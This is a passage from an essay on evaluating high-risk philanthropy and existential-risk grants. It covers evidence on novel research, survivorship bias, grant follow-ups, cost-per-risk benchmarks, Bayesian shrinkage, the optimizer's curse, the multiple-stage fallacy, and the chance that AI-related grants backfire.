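Random assignment does support the team's other main finding, that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The closest proposals scored about one point lower than the most distant ones, which the team attributes to specialists noticing more faults. When the team ranked proposals using only the closest experts' scores, they moved by 32 places on average, so a panel of specialists could easily reject a project that a mixed panel would have funded. The team thinks the specialists' ranking is more meaningful, particularly among the best proposals, though it had no direct measure of the proposals' quality.

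### How often novel work becomes a hit

*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) tracked 14 years of citations to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. An article counted as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and as highly novel if its novelty score was in the top 1% of its field. Only 11% of articles made any new combination.

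The highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year, and their citation counts were 15% more spread out. The advantage is modest in absolute terms. If 10 of every 1,000 ordinary articles reach that top 1%, about 14 of every 1,000 highly novel ones do. A funder who had to pay twice as much for each novel article would get fewer top-cited articles per dollar.

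The hits also took time to be recognized. Highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited during their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show an advantage. Recognition often came from other fields, and the journals that published highly novel work had impact factors 18% lower. A funder who reviews a grant after two years and consults only specialists in the grantee's own field may well dismiss work that later succeeds.

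However, the sample contains only published articles, so it leaves out projects that ran out of money or found nothing worth writing up. Suppose that 90% of ordinary projects lead to an article but only 60% of highly novel ones do. Then 1,000 ordinary projects would produce 9 hits and 1,000 novel projects would produce 8.4, so the novel projects would lose their advantage.

Even together, the two studies don't show that reviewers turn down the ideas most likely to become hits. Boudreau's team measured novelty by the keywords in proposals, Wang and colleagues measured it by the references in finished articles, and neither team followed a proposal from review to result. Both teams also studied ordinary academic research, so a funder considering a one-in-a-million project can't learn much from either study.

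### Famous successes and forgotten failures

Coefficient Giving bases much of its case for high-risk funding on history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for a new kind of agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, a large rise in crop yields in poor countries, which many people credit with saving about a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for the research behind the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment avoided the subject. The March of Dimes, an American charity, backed Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine although other scientists were sceptical. Coefficient Giving argues that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would probably still do a great deal of good per dollar.

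Even if the figure for the Green Revolution is a thousand times too high, the foundation's money would still have saved a million lives. The safe grant in Coefficient Giving's example prevents 500 deaths per $1 million, so it would take $2 billion of safe grants to save as many. The foundation could have wasted a lot of money on other projects and still done more good than it would have with safe grants.

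But a new funder can't assume that its own portfolio will contain a Green Revolution, and the list of successes doesn't show the odds. Relying on that list invites survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions from successes when the failures are no longer visible. Three famous successes could have come from 30 bold grants or from 30,000. A funder would have good reason to imitate the grant-makers in the first case and much less reason in the second.

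Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, reviewed a casebook of 100 of the "highest-achieving foundation initiatives" since 1900, which leaves out failures because it was chosen for successes. The organisation's case studies of how young fields grow were better in this respect because they included cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, neither of which has come close to what its early supporters hoped for.

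Some of Coefficient Giving's own successes arguably weren't long shots. In 2017 it began funding the laboratory of David Baker, who wanted to design proteins with machine learning and had trouble finding steady support for the idea. The approach was unproven, but Baker was already a leader in his field. He shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. The organisation was also the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for looser rules on building homes. This looks more like a long shot, because earlier reformers had failed repeatedly. The movement has since won major reforms in California and New York City.

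The same page lists some disappointments. Coefficient Giving paid for work on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and could be used against mosquitoes that carry malaria. The research has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved any lives. Advocates for pandemic preparedness never got most of the government money they asked for. Some scientists' projects stalled, and others were completed without moving their field forward.

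This record of failures is useful, but Coefficient Giving doesn't say how many grants belong in each group or how much they cost, so readers can't work out a success rate. Some verdicts could also change. Gene drives might save millions of lives in the 2030s, and a future legislature could undo the housing reforms.

### Attempts to count the hits

*How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), by Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford), suggests a way around survivorship bias. Wildeford worried that a funder without much skill at choosing projects would in effect give at random and get average results. He proposed taking the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000, adding up the good done by their greatest successes, and dividing it by their total spending. If the result was about as good as giving cash directly to poor people, he would be largely convinced that hits-based giving works.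 Nobody needs to identify the failures, because total spending already includes their cost. Wildeford offered $1,500 to anyone who did the work to his satisfaction.

In March 2017 a volunteer took on the project. Wildeford and a colleague wrote a more detailed plan, estimated that it would take 70 hours, and raised the payment to $2,000. The volunteer would choose five large aid funders that took big risks and five that preferred proven programmes. From each funder's ten largest grants, the volunteer would pick two that had probably done the most good and two that were probably average. Wildeford and his colleague would then rank the 40 grants without knowing who had made them. Hiding the funders' names was sensible, but the new plan lost the main advantage of the old one because it deliberately selected successes and no longer compared them with total spending.

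The study never got that far. In August 2017 Wildeford reported that the biggest foundations didn't publish enough data. Most had no public digital record of their grants, and the records that existed usually began after 2000.

In 2018, Rethink Priorities, which Wildeford co-founded, estimated the cost-effectiveness of developing seven vaccines. Three of them (smallpox, malaria and rotavirus) did more good per dollar than handing out mosquito nets, one of the best-tested ways to save lives. The advantage was only about twofold if the vaccines reached 60% of people, but it rose to 30-fold if the smallpox vaccine wiped out the disease. The other four did considerably worse than nets, and the Ebola vaccine was 40 times less cost-effective. Different assumptions could change these results a good deal. Still, the comparison suggests that in global health, where funders have a very good safe option,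 even a successful long shot may not do much better.

Venture capitalists keep better records, because investors want to know where their money went. In one dataset, funds that returned more than five times their investors' money made about 90% of their returns from about 20% of their deals. These funds also lost money on more deals than funds that returned two to five times. They stood out for the size of their biggest wins, which returned about 70 times the original investment, compared with about 20 times in an average fund.

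So a fund can have a high failure rate and still get excellent results. But the data don't show that taking more risks leads to higher returns, because they sort the funds by how well they did. A fund that took just as many risks and never had a big success would be near the bottom.

### Grants to reduce existential risk

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, began making smaller and more speculative grants in late 2018. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) tried to find out what had become of the projects from two of its rounds, at least two years after they were funded. He evaluated 23 grants and left out another five, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

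| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40% and said that part of him found it disappointing, though it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. But in his own table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. There was very little information on another six grants, so the true rate could be anywhere from 48%, if all six failed, to 74%, if all six succeeded.

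If each of 23 grants had a 90% chance of failure, about two would be expected to succeed. These grants did much better, but Sempere judged each by its own aims, a far lower standard than a hit. He published two of his evaluations as examples. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about keeping advanced AI under control. The average audience for his videos rose from about 20,000 views to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but added that nobody knew whether the videos had produced any new researchers or donors. A community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism received $50,000. Its organiser told Sempere that the money had kept it open until 2020, when it could support itself. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, but noted that the case for the centre's impact was about the same as three years earlier.

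One reader thought so many successes meant that the fund wasn't taking enough risk, but another pointed out that a single grant might have done 99% of the good, and that it could even be one of those rated below expectations. The categories don't measure how much good each grant did, which is what matters most for hits-based giving.

Sempere relied mainly on quick online searches and acknowledged that he might have missed things. He first took a lack of search results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that several people had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. He kept most of his evaluations private, partly to avoid embarrassing people who had taken a reasonable risk, so outsiders can't check them. He also observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to perform significantly better, which agrees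 with Coefficient Giving's experience.

There has been little public follow-up. A manager of the fund later wrote that it had commissioned more evaluations and was unhappy with the results. The manager had also lost enthusiasm for speculative advocacy projects, partly because the few the fund supported had rarely worked out.

EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund. According to *Closing the LTFF*, few other funders supported AI safety when it started in 2017, and several now make many grants. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a replacement that will give money early and quickly and be "tolerant of failure". HHMI's results partly support that policy, but HHMI was choosing among scientists with long records. A fund that backs people at the start of their careers has much less evidence for judging applicants, so it is more important for it to publish what happened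 to its grants.

### Catastrophes that never happen

Even with better records, existential-risk funders would have a problem that HHMI doesn't. They can count articles, videos and new researchers, but their grants are meant to make a catastrophe less likely, and they can't observe whether a grant prevented one.

Suppose that humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction every year. A grant has either lowered this to 0.9% or raised it to 1.1%, and the funder thinks the two are equally likely. Fifty years later, humanity is still alive. The chance of surviving that long was 63.6% if the grant helped and 57.5% if it did harm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the grant helped is now

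0.636 ÷ (0.636 + 0.575) = 52.5%.

After half a century, the funder's confidence has risen only from 50% to 52.5%. Very few grants could change the annual risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, as this one was assumed to, so a realistic grant would barely move the figure. Survivorship bias also affects the evaluators, because anyone who looks back on the grant must live in a world where humanity survived.

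Smaller disasters can provide some evidence. If a grant paid for a system to detect new diseases, the next ordinary epidemic would test it. Only a global catastrophe would fully test the sealed settlement, but its inhabitants could find out whether they can live there for ten years without outside help.

Harm is even easier to miss. Citation counts can't go below zero, so they don't show which projects left the world worse off. If a grant trains 50 researchers who go on to speed up a dangerous technology, the final report will probably count them as 50 successes. Even when a grant gets a lot of attention, as Coefficient Giving's 2017 grant to OpenAI did, people can disagree for years about whether it made the world safer.

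## How to estimate the chance that a long shot works

Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented, so a funder has to estimate the grant's effect in advance, usually by breaking the project into steps. For example, a biologist might ask for $2 million to engineer a houseplant that removes viruses from the air. With enough of these plants in homes, offices and hospitals, an engineered pandemic would spread more slowly and be less likely to destroy civilisation. The plant and the numbers below are invented, but the method works for real proposals too.

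### From a plan to a number

The funder first has to define success. Because the money is for reducing existential risk, success here means that humanity's total existential risk this century is one percentage point lower than it would otherwise have been. Healthy plants and satisfied customers are not enough. If engineered pandemics have a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a 1% relative reduction in that risk removes only 0.03 percentage points. Lowering it by a full point removes a third of the risk, which is a lot to expect from a houseplant project.

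Next, the funder lists the steps that lead to success and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have worked.

| Step | Chance, if all earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| The team grows a plant that removes viruses in the laboratory | 0.1 |
| The plant also works in ordinary rooms | 0.2 |
| Enough people buy it | 0.1 |
| It lowers existential risk by one percentage point | 0.05 |

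The chance that all four succeed is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying by the one-point effect gives an expected reduction of 0.0001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, or one millionth. This ignores partial success. A plant that worked only in hospitals might remove a tenth of a point, and a fuller estimate would include that outcome with its own probability.

The funder then subtracts what would happen without the grant to find the grant's marginal contribution. If nobody else would develop the plant, there is nothing to subtract. But if another laboratory had a 1 in 25,000 chance of achieving the same result in time, the grant would raise the chance only from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 10,000, and its expected effect would fall to 6 × 10⁻⁷. If the grant merely made the plant available two years sooner, it would lower the risk only during those two years.

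Finally, the funder divides the cost by the effect. If a $2 million grant reduces existential risk by 10⁻⁶, it costs $200 million per 0.01 percentage points of risk reduced. That assumes the $2 million is the whole cost. If existential-risk funders would have to spend another $50 million whenever the first step succeeded, the expected cost would be 2 + 0.1 × 50 = $7 million, or $700 million per 0.01 percentage points.

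### What a reduction in risk costs

To know whether $200 million is a good price, the funder needs a benchmark. Coefficient Giving has a "bar for impact", the minimum expected return that justifies a grant. For existential risk, *.01% Fund* (2022), by a researcher who writes as Linch, gives a rough public figure. It proposes a fund for projects that could remove at least 0.01 percentage points of existential risk if everything went well, and suggests a price of $100 million to $1 billion per 0.01 points, counting people's time as well as money. At those prices, $2 million should buy a reduction of between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, a range that includes the houseplant's 10⁻⁶.

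In a note from September 2022, Linch called the prices in this range "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust", thought the true cost was more likely to be higher than lower, and worried that other people would base large decisions on these figures. When a commenter asked how much existing projects reduced existential risk, Linch had no estimate for any of them. At the time of the note, Linch had no plans to start the fund.

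*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* appeared later, although its author had done the work some years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive. It gives three prices, each from a different argument:

- **$5.4 million per 0.01 points.** If the people who fund this work spent all their money and brought existential risk down to zero, they would have paid about this much. A funder should jump at anything so cheap.
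- **$3 billion.** This is what humanity would pay for a project that employed 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and took the risk from 100% to zero. A dearer project could not solve the problem even with the whole world behind it.
- **$1.8 million to $1.25 billion.** This is an estimate for AI safety research, from guesses about the size of the field, its cost and how much risk it has removed.

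The highest price for AI safety research is almost 700 times the lowest, mainly because the author guessed that the whole field had reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. SoGive suspected that the field was smaller and had reduced risk by more than the author assumed, but that each person in it cost more. The $5.4 million figure is also out of date, because it rises with the amount of money available and the main AI safety funders expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

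| Price per 0.01 points | What $2 million should buy, in millionths |
|---|---|
| $5.4 million (fund eagerly) | 37 |
| $100 million (Linch's low price) | 2 |
| $200 million (the houseplant) | 1 |
| $1 billion (Linch's high price) | 0.2 |
| $3 billion (never pay more) | 0.07 |

The houseplant looks respectable in this company, though nowhere near good enough to fund eagerly.

The houseplant's effect also depends on other dangers, because people who survive a pandemic can still die in another catastrophe. One of Linch's readers gave an extreme example. If there are no other risks, a project that removes a 1% risk raises humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. If other, independent risks have a 99% chance of destroying humanity anyway, the same project raises it from 0.99% to 1%, a gain of 0.01 percentage points. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone should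 therefore expect very little from the houseplant, however well it works.

### Why the value of the future cancels out

None of these prices depends on how many people might live in the future. If a grant lowers existential risk by *r*, the future is worth *V*, and the grant costs *c*, its value per dollar is *rV*/*c*. For two grants, A and B, the ratio is

(*r*_A × *V* ÷ *c*_A) ÷ (*r*_B × *V* ÷ *c*_B) = (*r*_A ÷ *c*_A) ÷ (*r*_B ÷ *c*_B).

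Suppose the alternative to the houseplant is another $2 million grant with an expected reduction of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If 10⁵⁰ lives are at stake, the houseplant saves an expected 10⁴⁴ and the alternative half as many. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the figures are 8,000 and 4,000. The houseplant is twice as good either way, so an applicant who argues only that the future is large has given the funder no reason to prefer the proposal to any other existential-risk grant.

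The value of the future matters when a funder compares the houseplant with malaria nets. When a funder compares two grants that both protect the future, that value cancels exactly only if they protect the same future. A grant that prevents extinction and one that prevents a permanent dictatorship might protect futures of different value, but the funder then needs only the ratio of the two values.

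A reduction in risk can be worth far more than a funder should pay for it, though people often confuse the two amounts. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. For a country of 340 million people, that comes to $340 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk avoided, even if future generations count for nothing. Open Philanthropy once used a figure of $20 billion. Neither figure accounts for how cheaply someone could buy the reduction. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* compares this to buying headphones. Its author valued a good pair at $6,000 or more, but would have been foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, the houseplant could be worth far more than $2 million and still be a poor purchase if another grant removes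 the same risk for a tenth of the price.

### Shrinking a high estimate

The estimate of 10⁻⁶ comes from multiplying several guesses, and Karnofsky thought funders should never take such a number at face value. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argued that a very high estimate is probably too high even if the method is as likely to underestimate as to overestimate. Very good opportunities are rare, so when a rough calculation seems to show one, a large error is the more likely explanation.

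Karnofsky's example was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. It treated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. Moving an uncertain estimate towards what is typical is called shrinkage.

A grant has no reviews to count, so Karnofsky used a formula that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had worked out for him. Let θ be the true value of a grant and *x* the estimate. Before seeing the estimate, the funder believes that θ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0, which stands for a typical project, and a standard deviation of τ. This belief is the prior. The estimate is the true value plus a random error, also normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible θ, given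 the estimate, is proportional to

exp(−θ² ÷ 2τ²) × exp(−(*x* − θ)² ÷ 2σ²).

This is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. The peak is where θ ÷ τ² = (*x* − θ) ÷ σ², and solving for θ gives

θ = *x* × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

If true values have a spread of 1 and the estimate has an error spread of 3, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 10 × 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 1. With an error spread of 1 it would shrink only to 5, and with an error spread of 10 it would shrink to 0.1. More evidence reduces the error. Nine independent estimates of 10, each with an error spread of 3, have a combined error spread of 1, so the adjusted value rises to 5. This is why Karnofsky gave more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of argument.

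The same tenfold cut would lower the houseplant's estimated risk reduction from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, half the smallest reduction that would justify $2 million at Linch's prices. It would then cost $2 billion per 0.01 percentage points. The funder would turn it down without having found a fault in any of the four steps.

Whether the cut should be tenfold is a matter of judgement, because nobody has measured either spread. It also isn't clear whether to compare the houseplant with other biotechnology projects, other attempts to prevent pandemics, or all the strange proposals that funders have received. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's essay, showed how much the prior matters. He took an estimate that one kind of health charity could save a life for $100 and assumed that this was better than 95% of such charities. The typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities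 differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, but for about $4,500 if they differed by a factor of 10,000.

A funder can also mistakenly shrink the same estimate twice. Suppose the 0.1 for the first step already reflects how often similar laboratory projects succeed. That figure then includes part of the downward adjustment toward the prior, so applying the full adjustment would count that part twice.

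Some people who know their estimates are rough multiply them by a small number, such as 1% or even 0.01%. Karnofsky thought this could be far too generous. Suppose a mugger claims an effect of size *X*, and the claim is so rough that its error spread is also *X*. If true values have a spread of 1, the shrinkage formula gives *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), or a little less than 1/*X*. For a claim of one million, multiplying by 0.01% leaves an expected value of 100, whereas shrinkage leaves about one millionth. The mugger can always make the offer look worthwhile under a fixed discount by naming a larger number, but doing so under shrinkage lowers the offer's expected value.

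### The optimizer's curse

Funders compare many proposals and pick those with the highest estimates, which makes overestimates more likely to win. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The figure is about 2 with 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

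Now suppose a funder receives 30 proposals that would each reduce existential risk by 10⁻⁸, and that an estimate is typically off by a factor of 10 in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 100 times too high, or around 10⁻⁶, which is the houseplant's score. The funder should therefore be much more suspicious of that score if it is the highest of 30 than if it belongs to the only proposal received.

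The remedy is to shrink all the estimates before ranking them, and to shrink the noisiest ones most. Technology companies do something similar when they choose the best of many experiments. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested such a method at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong. But shrinkage removes the bias only if the assumed prior matches the real one (*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, 2019). Meta can learn how much real effects vary by running thousands of experiments, while an existential-risk funder has no such record to check its prior against.

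Giving up on numbers doesn't help. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) observes that a funder who relies on impressions is still comparing uncertain options and picking the one that seems best. When asked whether a fund that demanded numbers would attract absurd claims, Linch replied that people who describe their projects in words exaggerate too, but are harder to catch. Linch also thought that overestimates would do limited damage with small early grants, because later funders could be more sceptical before spending tens of millions.

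### Whether shrinkage rules out existential-risk grants

Shrinkage can defeat the case for the houseplant, but it does not necessarily defeat the case for every grant whose value depends on a small chance of preventing a catastrophe. Critics of Karnofsky's essay replied that large estimates shrank so much in his examples because of the prior he chose. On a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 10 is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than a value of 0, so the prior had all but ruled out a large effect before anyone made an estimate.

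Real differences between projects seem to be much larger than a normal curve would predict. Vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. Asteroid searches are a plausible example from existential risk. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once in 100 million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. Searches that cost roughly $100 million established that no such impact was imminent. If they removed all of that century's risk, they prevented an expected 8,000 deaths among people now alive, at about $12,500 each. That is a good result even without counting future generations, but it works out to $10 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed, which is ten times Linch's highest price.

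In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Toby Ord agreed that estimates should move towards the prior. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test, for example, will probably score lower on the next. But he denied that a normal or log-normal prior (one in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed) was right for cases like Pascal's mugging. The choice of prior matters because its tail, which gives the chance of very large effects, can determine whether a far-fetched proposal gets funded.

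Suppose that similar grants typically reduce existential risk by 10⁻⁸, with a standard deviation of one factor of 10, and that the error in the houseplant's estimate has the same spread. On a logarithmic scale, the adjusted estimate is halfway between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, at 10⁻⁷. This is the same tenfold cut as before, but 10⁻⁷ is now only the median. The mean is 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is back inside Linch's range. It is higher than the median because a true value ten times above the median raises the average much more than one ten times below lowers it.

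A power law has an even heavier tail. Under this kind of prior, the chance of an effect larger than *X* is proportional to *X* raised to a negative power, −α. If the error multiplies the true value, as in the last example, shrinkage reduces every estimate far out in the tail by the same fraction. A claim a thousand times bigger is still a thousand times bigger after the adjustment, so a mugger can still succeed by claiming more. If α is 1 or less, the expected value of a grant is infinite before the funder has read the proposal. A funder who adopts a power-law prior therefore needs some reason other than shrinkage to turn muggers away.

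Karnofsky and his critics disagreed less than their models suggest. He agreed that a well-supported existential-risk grant could still look worthwhile after the adjustment, and they agreed that a huge payoff wasn't enough to justify a proposal. Good evidence can also overcome a very low prior. If a computer picks a whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ at random, the chance of any particular number is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but one look at the screen is enough to be fairly sure which number it picked. There is no such evidence for the houseplant, because nobody has seen it remove a virus.

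### When a chain of steps is too pessimistic

Breaking a project into a chain of steps can also make it look much less likely to succeed than it is. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that a person can list the stages on the way to almost any outcome, give each one a moderate probability, and multiply these to get a tiny number.

In Arbital's example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage give a 1.6% chance of passing all six. A low figure may have been reasonable in advance, but Silver's reasoning also implied that if Trump passed the first four stages, he would still have only a 25% chance of passing the last two. Passing four stages would have shown that he was a much stronger candidate than he had seemed at the start.

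A calculation shows how large this error can be. Suppose a project has four steps, and a funder who considers each step separately gives it a 20% chance. Multiplying gives 0.16%. But suppose that success depends on the team. There is a 10% chance that the team is excellent and would pass each step 80% of the time, and a 90% chance that it is ordinary and would pass each step 13.3% of the time. Each step still has a 20% chance when considered alone. The chance of passing all four is now

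0.1 × 0.8⁴ + 0.9 × 0.133⁴ = 4.1%,

which is about 26 times higher. Each success makes it more likely that the team is excellent, so the correct probabilities for the four steps are 20%, 40%, 67% and 77%.

The houseplant estimate of 1 in 10,000 stands if the funder really chose each probability in the table by assuming that all earlier steps had succeeded. But a funder can easily label the probabilities that way and still guess each one separately. A plant that worked in ordinary rooms would have to be remarkably powerful, which should help both its sales and its effect on a pandemic. Raising the third probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and the fourth from 0.05 to 0.15 would make the whole estimate six times higher.

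People are also reluctant to give a step a probability close to 1. Ten steps at 80% each give an 11% chance of success, while ten at 98% give 82%. A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same goal. If the biologist's plant died in ordinary rooms but the engineered enzyme worked in ventilation filters, the project could succeed without passing the second step.

Jeff Kaufman, whose calculation about cryonics Yudkowsky had criticised, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He said he had wanted cryonics to work, had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up, and would have signed up if his estimate had reached it. In his view, listing the steps makes people think them through and counters the usual tendency to underestimate how long and difficult a project will be. That seems right for long shots, whose supporters are usually optimistic already.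 The funder just has to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened.

Applicants can make the opposite mistake, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. They list ways to succeed rather than obstacles, and overestimate the chance of each. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance that at least one works. If the true figure for each route is 0.5%, the combined chance is about 5%.

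### When the calculation is wrong

All of these methods assume that the reasoning behind the estimate is basically sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined what happens when it might not be. They were interested in scientific reports that give a very low probability of disaster. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the report's argument is sound, then

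P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of disaster if its argument is correct. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The total probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

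Ord and colleagues thought that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw was optimistic. They cited an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, and hospitals give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. The literature on estimating grants also contains errors. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their figures for expected disappointment because of a simulation error. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* mentions a model in which $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per 0.01 percentage points. If the 0.6% means percentage points, the correct range is $133 million to $333 million,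 about 83 times as high.

An argument can go wrong in its background theory, in its model of the particular case, or in its arithmetic. For the houseplant, the theory is the science of how viruses travel through air, and the model is the list of four steps. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 90% and the arithmetic 99.9%, the chance that all three are right is

0.99 × 0.9 × 0.999 = 89%.

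That leaves an 11% chance of a serious flaw. Suppose the true chance of success, if there is a flaw, could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then between 0.9 and 2 in 10,000, close to the original estimate. The funder can also ask for a second opinion based on different reasoning. If each argument independently has an 11% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is only 1.2%.

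Much smaller estimates are less useful once we allow for errors in the reasoning behind them. Suppose an applicant calculates that another project has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of success. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and the chance of success in that case could be as high as one in a million, then the overall chance could be anywhere from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The calculation has hardly narrowed the possibilities. Physicists have had the same difficulty with very small risks. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made in the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster, but nobody can be that sure that the theory behind such a number is right.

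The grant's expected effect could be negative even if, as the applicant might argue, this uncertainty means that the real chance of success is probably much higher than 10⁻¹⁵. If the reasoning behind the houseplant is wrong, the plant might do nothing, help in a way that nobody predicted, or release something that makes the next pandemic worse. A similar argument from uncertainty does work for disasters, because if a report puts the risk at almost zero, nearly any mistake means that the risk is higher.

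## When strategies conflict: speeding up or slowing down AI

The estimates so far are based on the assumption that a successful project makes the world safer, which can be the hardest thing to establish. A grant that changes the speed of AI development might lower existential risk or raise it, and people who fear the same catastrophe fund both efforts to speed it up and efforts to slow it down.

### When a loss can go below zero

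A project's direction of effect is whether it lowers or raises existential risk, if it has any effect at all. A grant backfires when it raises the risk that the funder wanted to lower. Suppose a project lowers the risk by *d* with probability *q* and otherwise raises it by the same amount. The expected reduction is

*q* × *d* − (1 − *q*) × *d* = (2*q* − 1)*d*.

At *q* = 0.52 this is 0.04*d*, a small benefit. At *q* = 0.47 it is −0.06*d*, and the funder should pay to prevent the project. Very few people could tell these two probabilities apart, yet they lead to opposite decisions. A larger payoff doesn't help, because *d* multiplies the benefit and the harm equally. A better chance of having an effect doesn't help either. If the project has a 1% chance of changing anything, the two results become 0.0004*d* and −0.0006*d*, and hiring a team twice as likely to succeed doubles both.

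The harm can also be larger than the benefit. If a project could lower the risk by *g* or raise it by *l*, it is worth funding only when *q*, the probability that it lowers the risk, is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). When the possible harm is three times the possible benefit, the funder needs to be more than 75% sure that the project would lower the risk.

This makes it valuable to investigate whether the project would help or harm before funding it. At *q* = 0.52, funding it without investigating is worth 0.04*d*. A funder who could learn the answer first, and fund the project only if it would help, would expect 0.52*d*, which is 13 times as much. Real investigations are never that conclusive, but a month spent with the project's best-informed critics could easily be worth more than a larger budget.

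Comparing grants to start-up investments hides the harm that grants can do. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* recommends that donors copy venture capitalists and accept many failures. A reader objected that a limited company can't be worth less than nothing to its shareholders, however much damage it does to other people. A grant can do worse than waste money, because it can publicise dangerous information, pay for a dangerous experiment or make AI companies race harder. Suppose a fund has 3 great successes and 97 failures. If the failures had no effect, the fund did very well, but if 4 of them each did as much harm as a success did good, it made the world worse, even though its list of successes would be the same.

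### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then pausing

Nick Bostrom's earlier work persuaded many people that preventing extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines the other side and asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing if it worked as intended, but it might kill everybody if it didn't.

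Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in the paper, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct.

His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If they could keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. It raises life expectancy if

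(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

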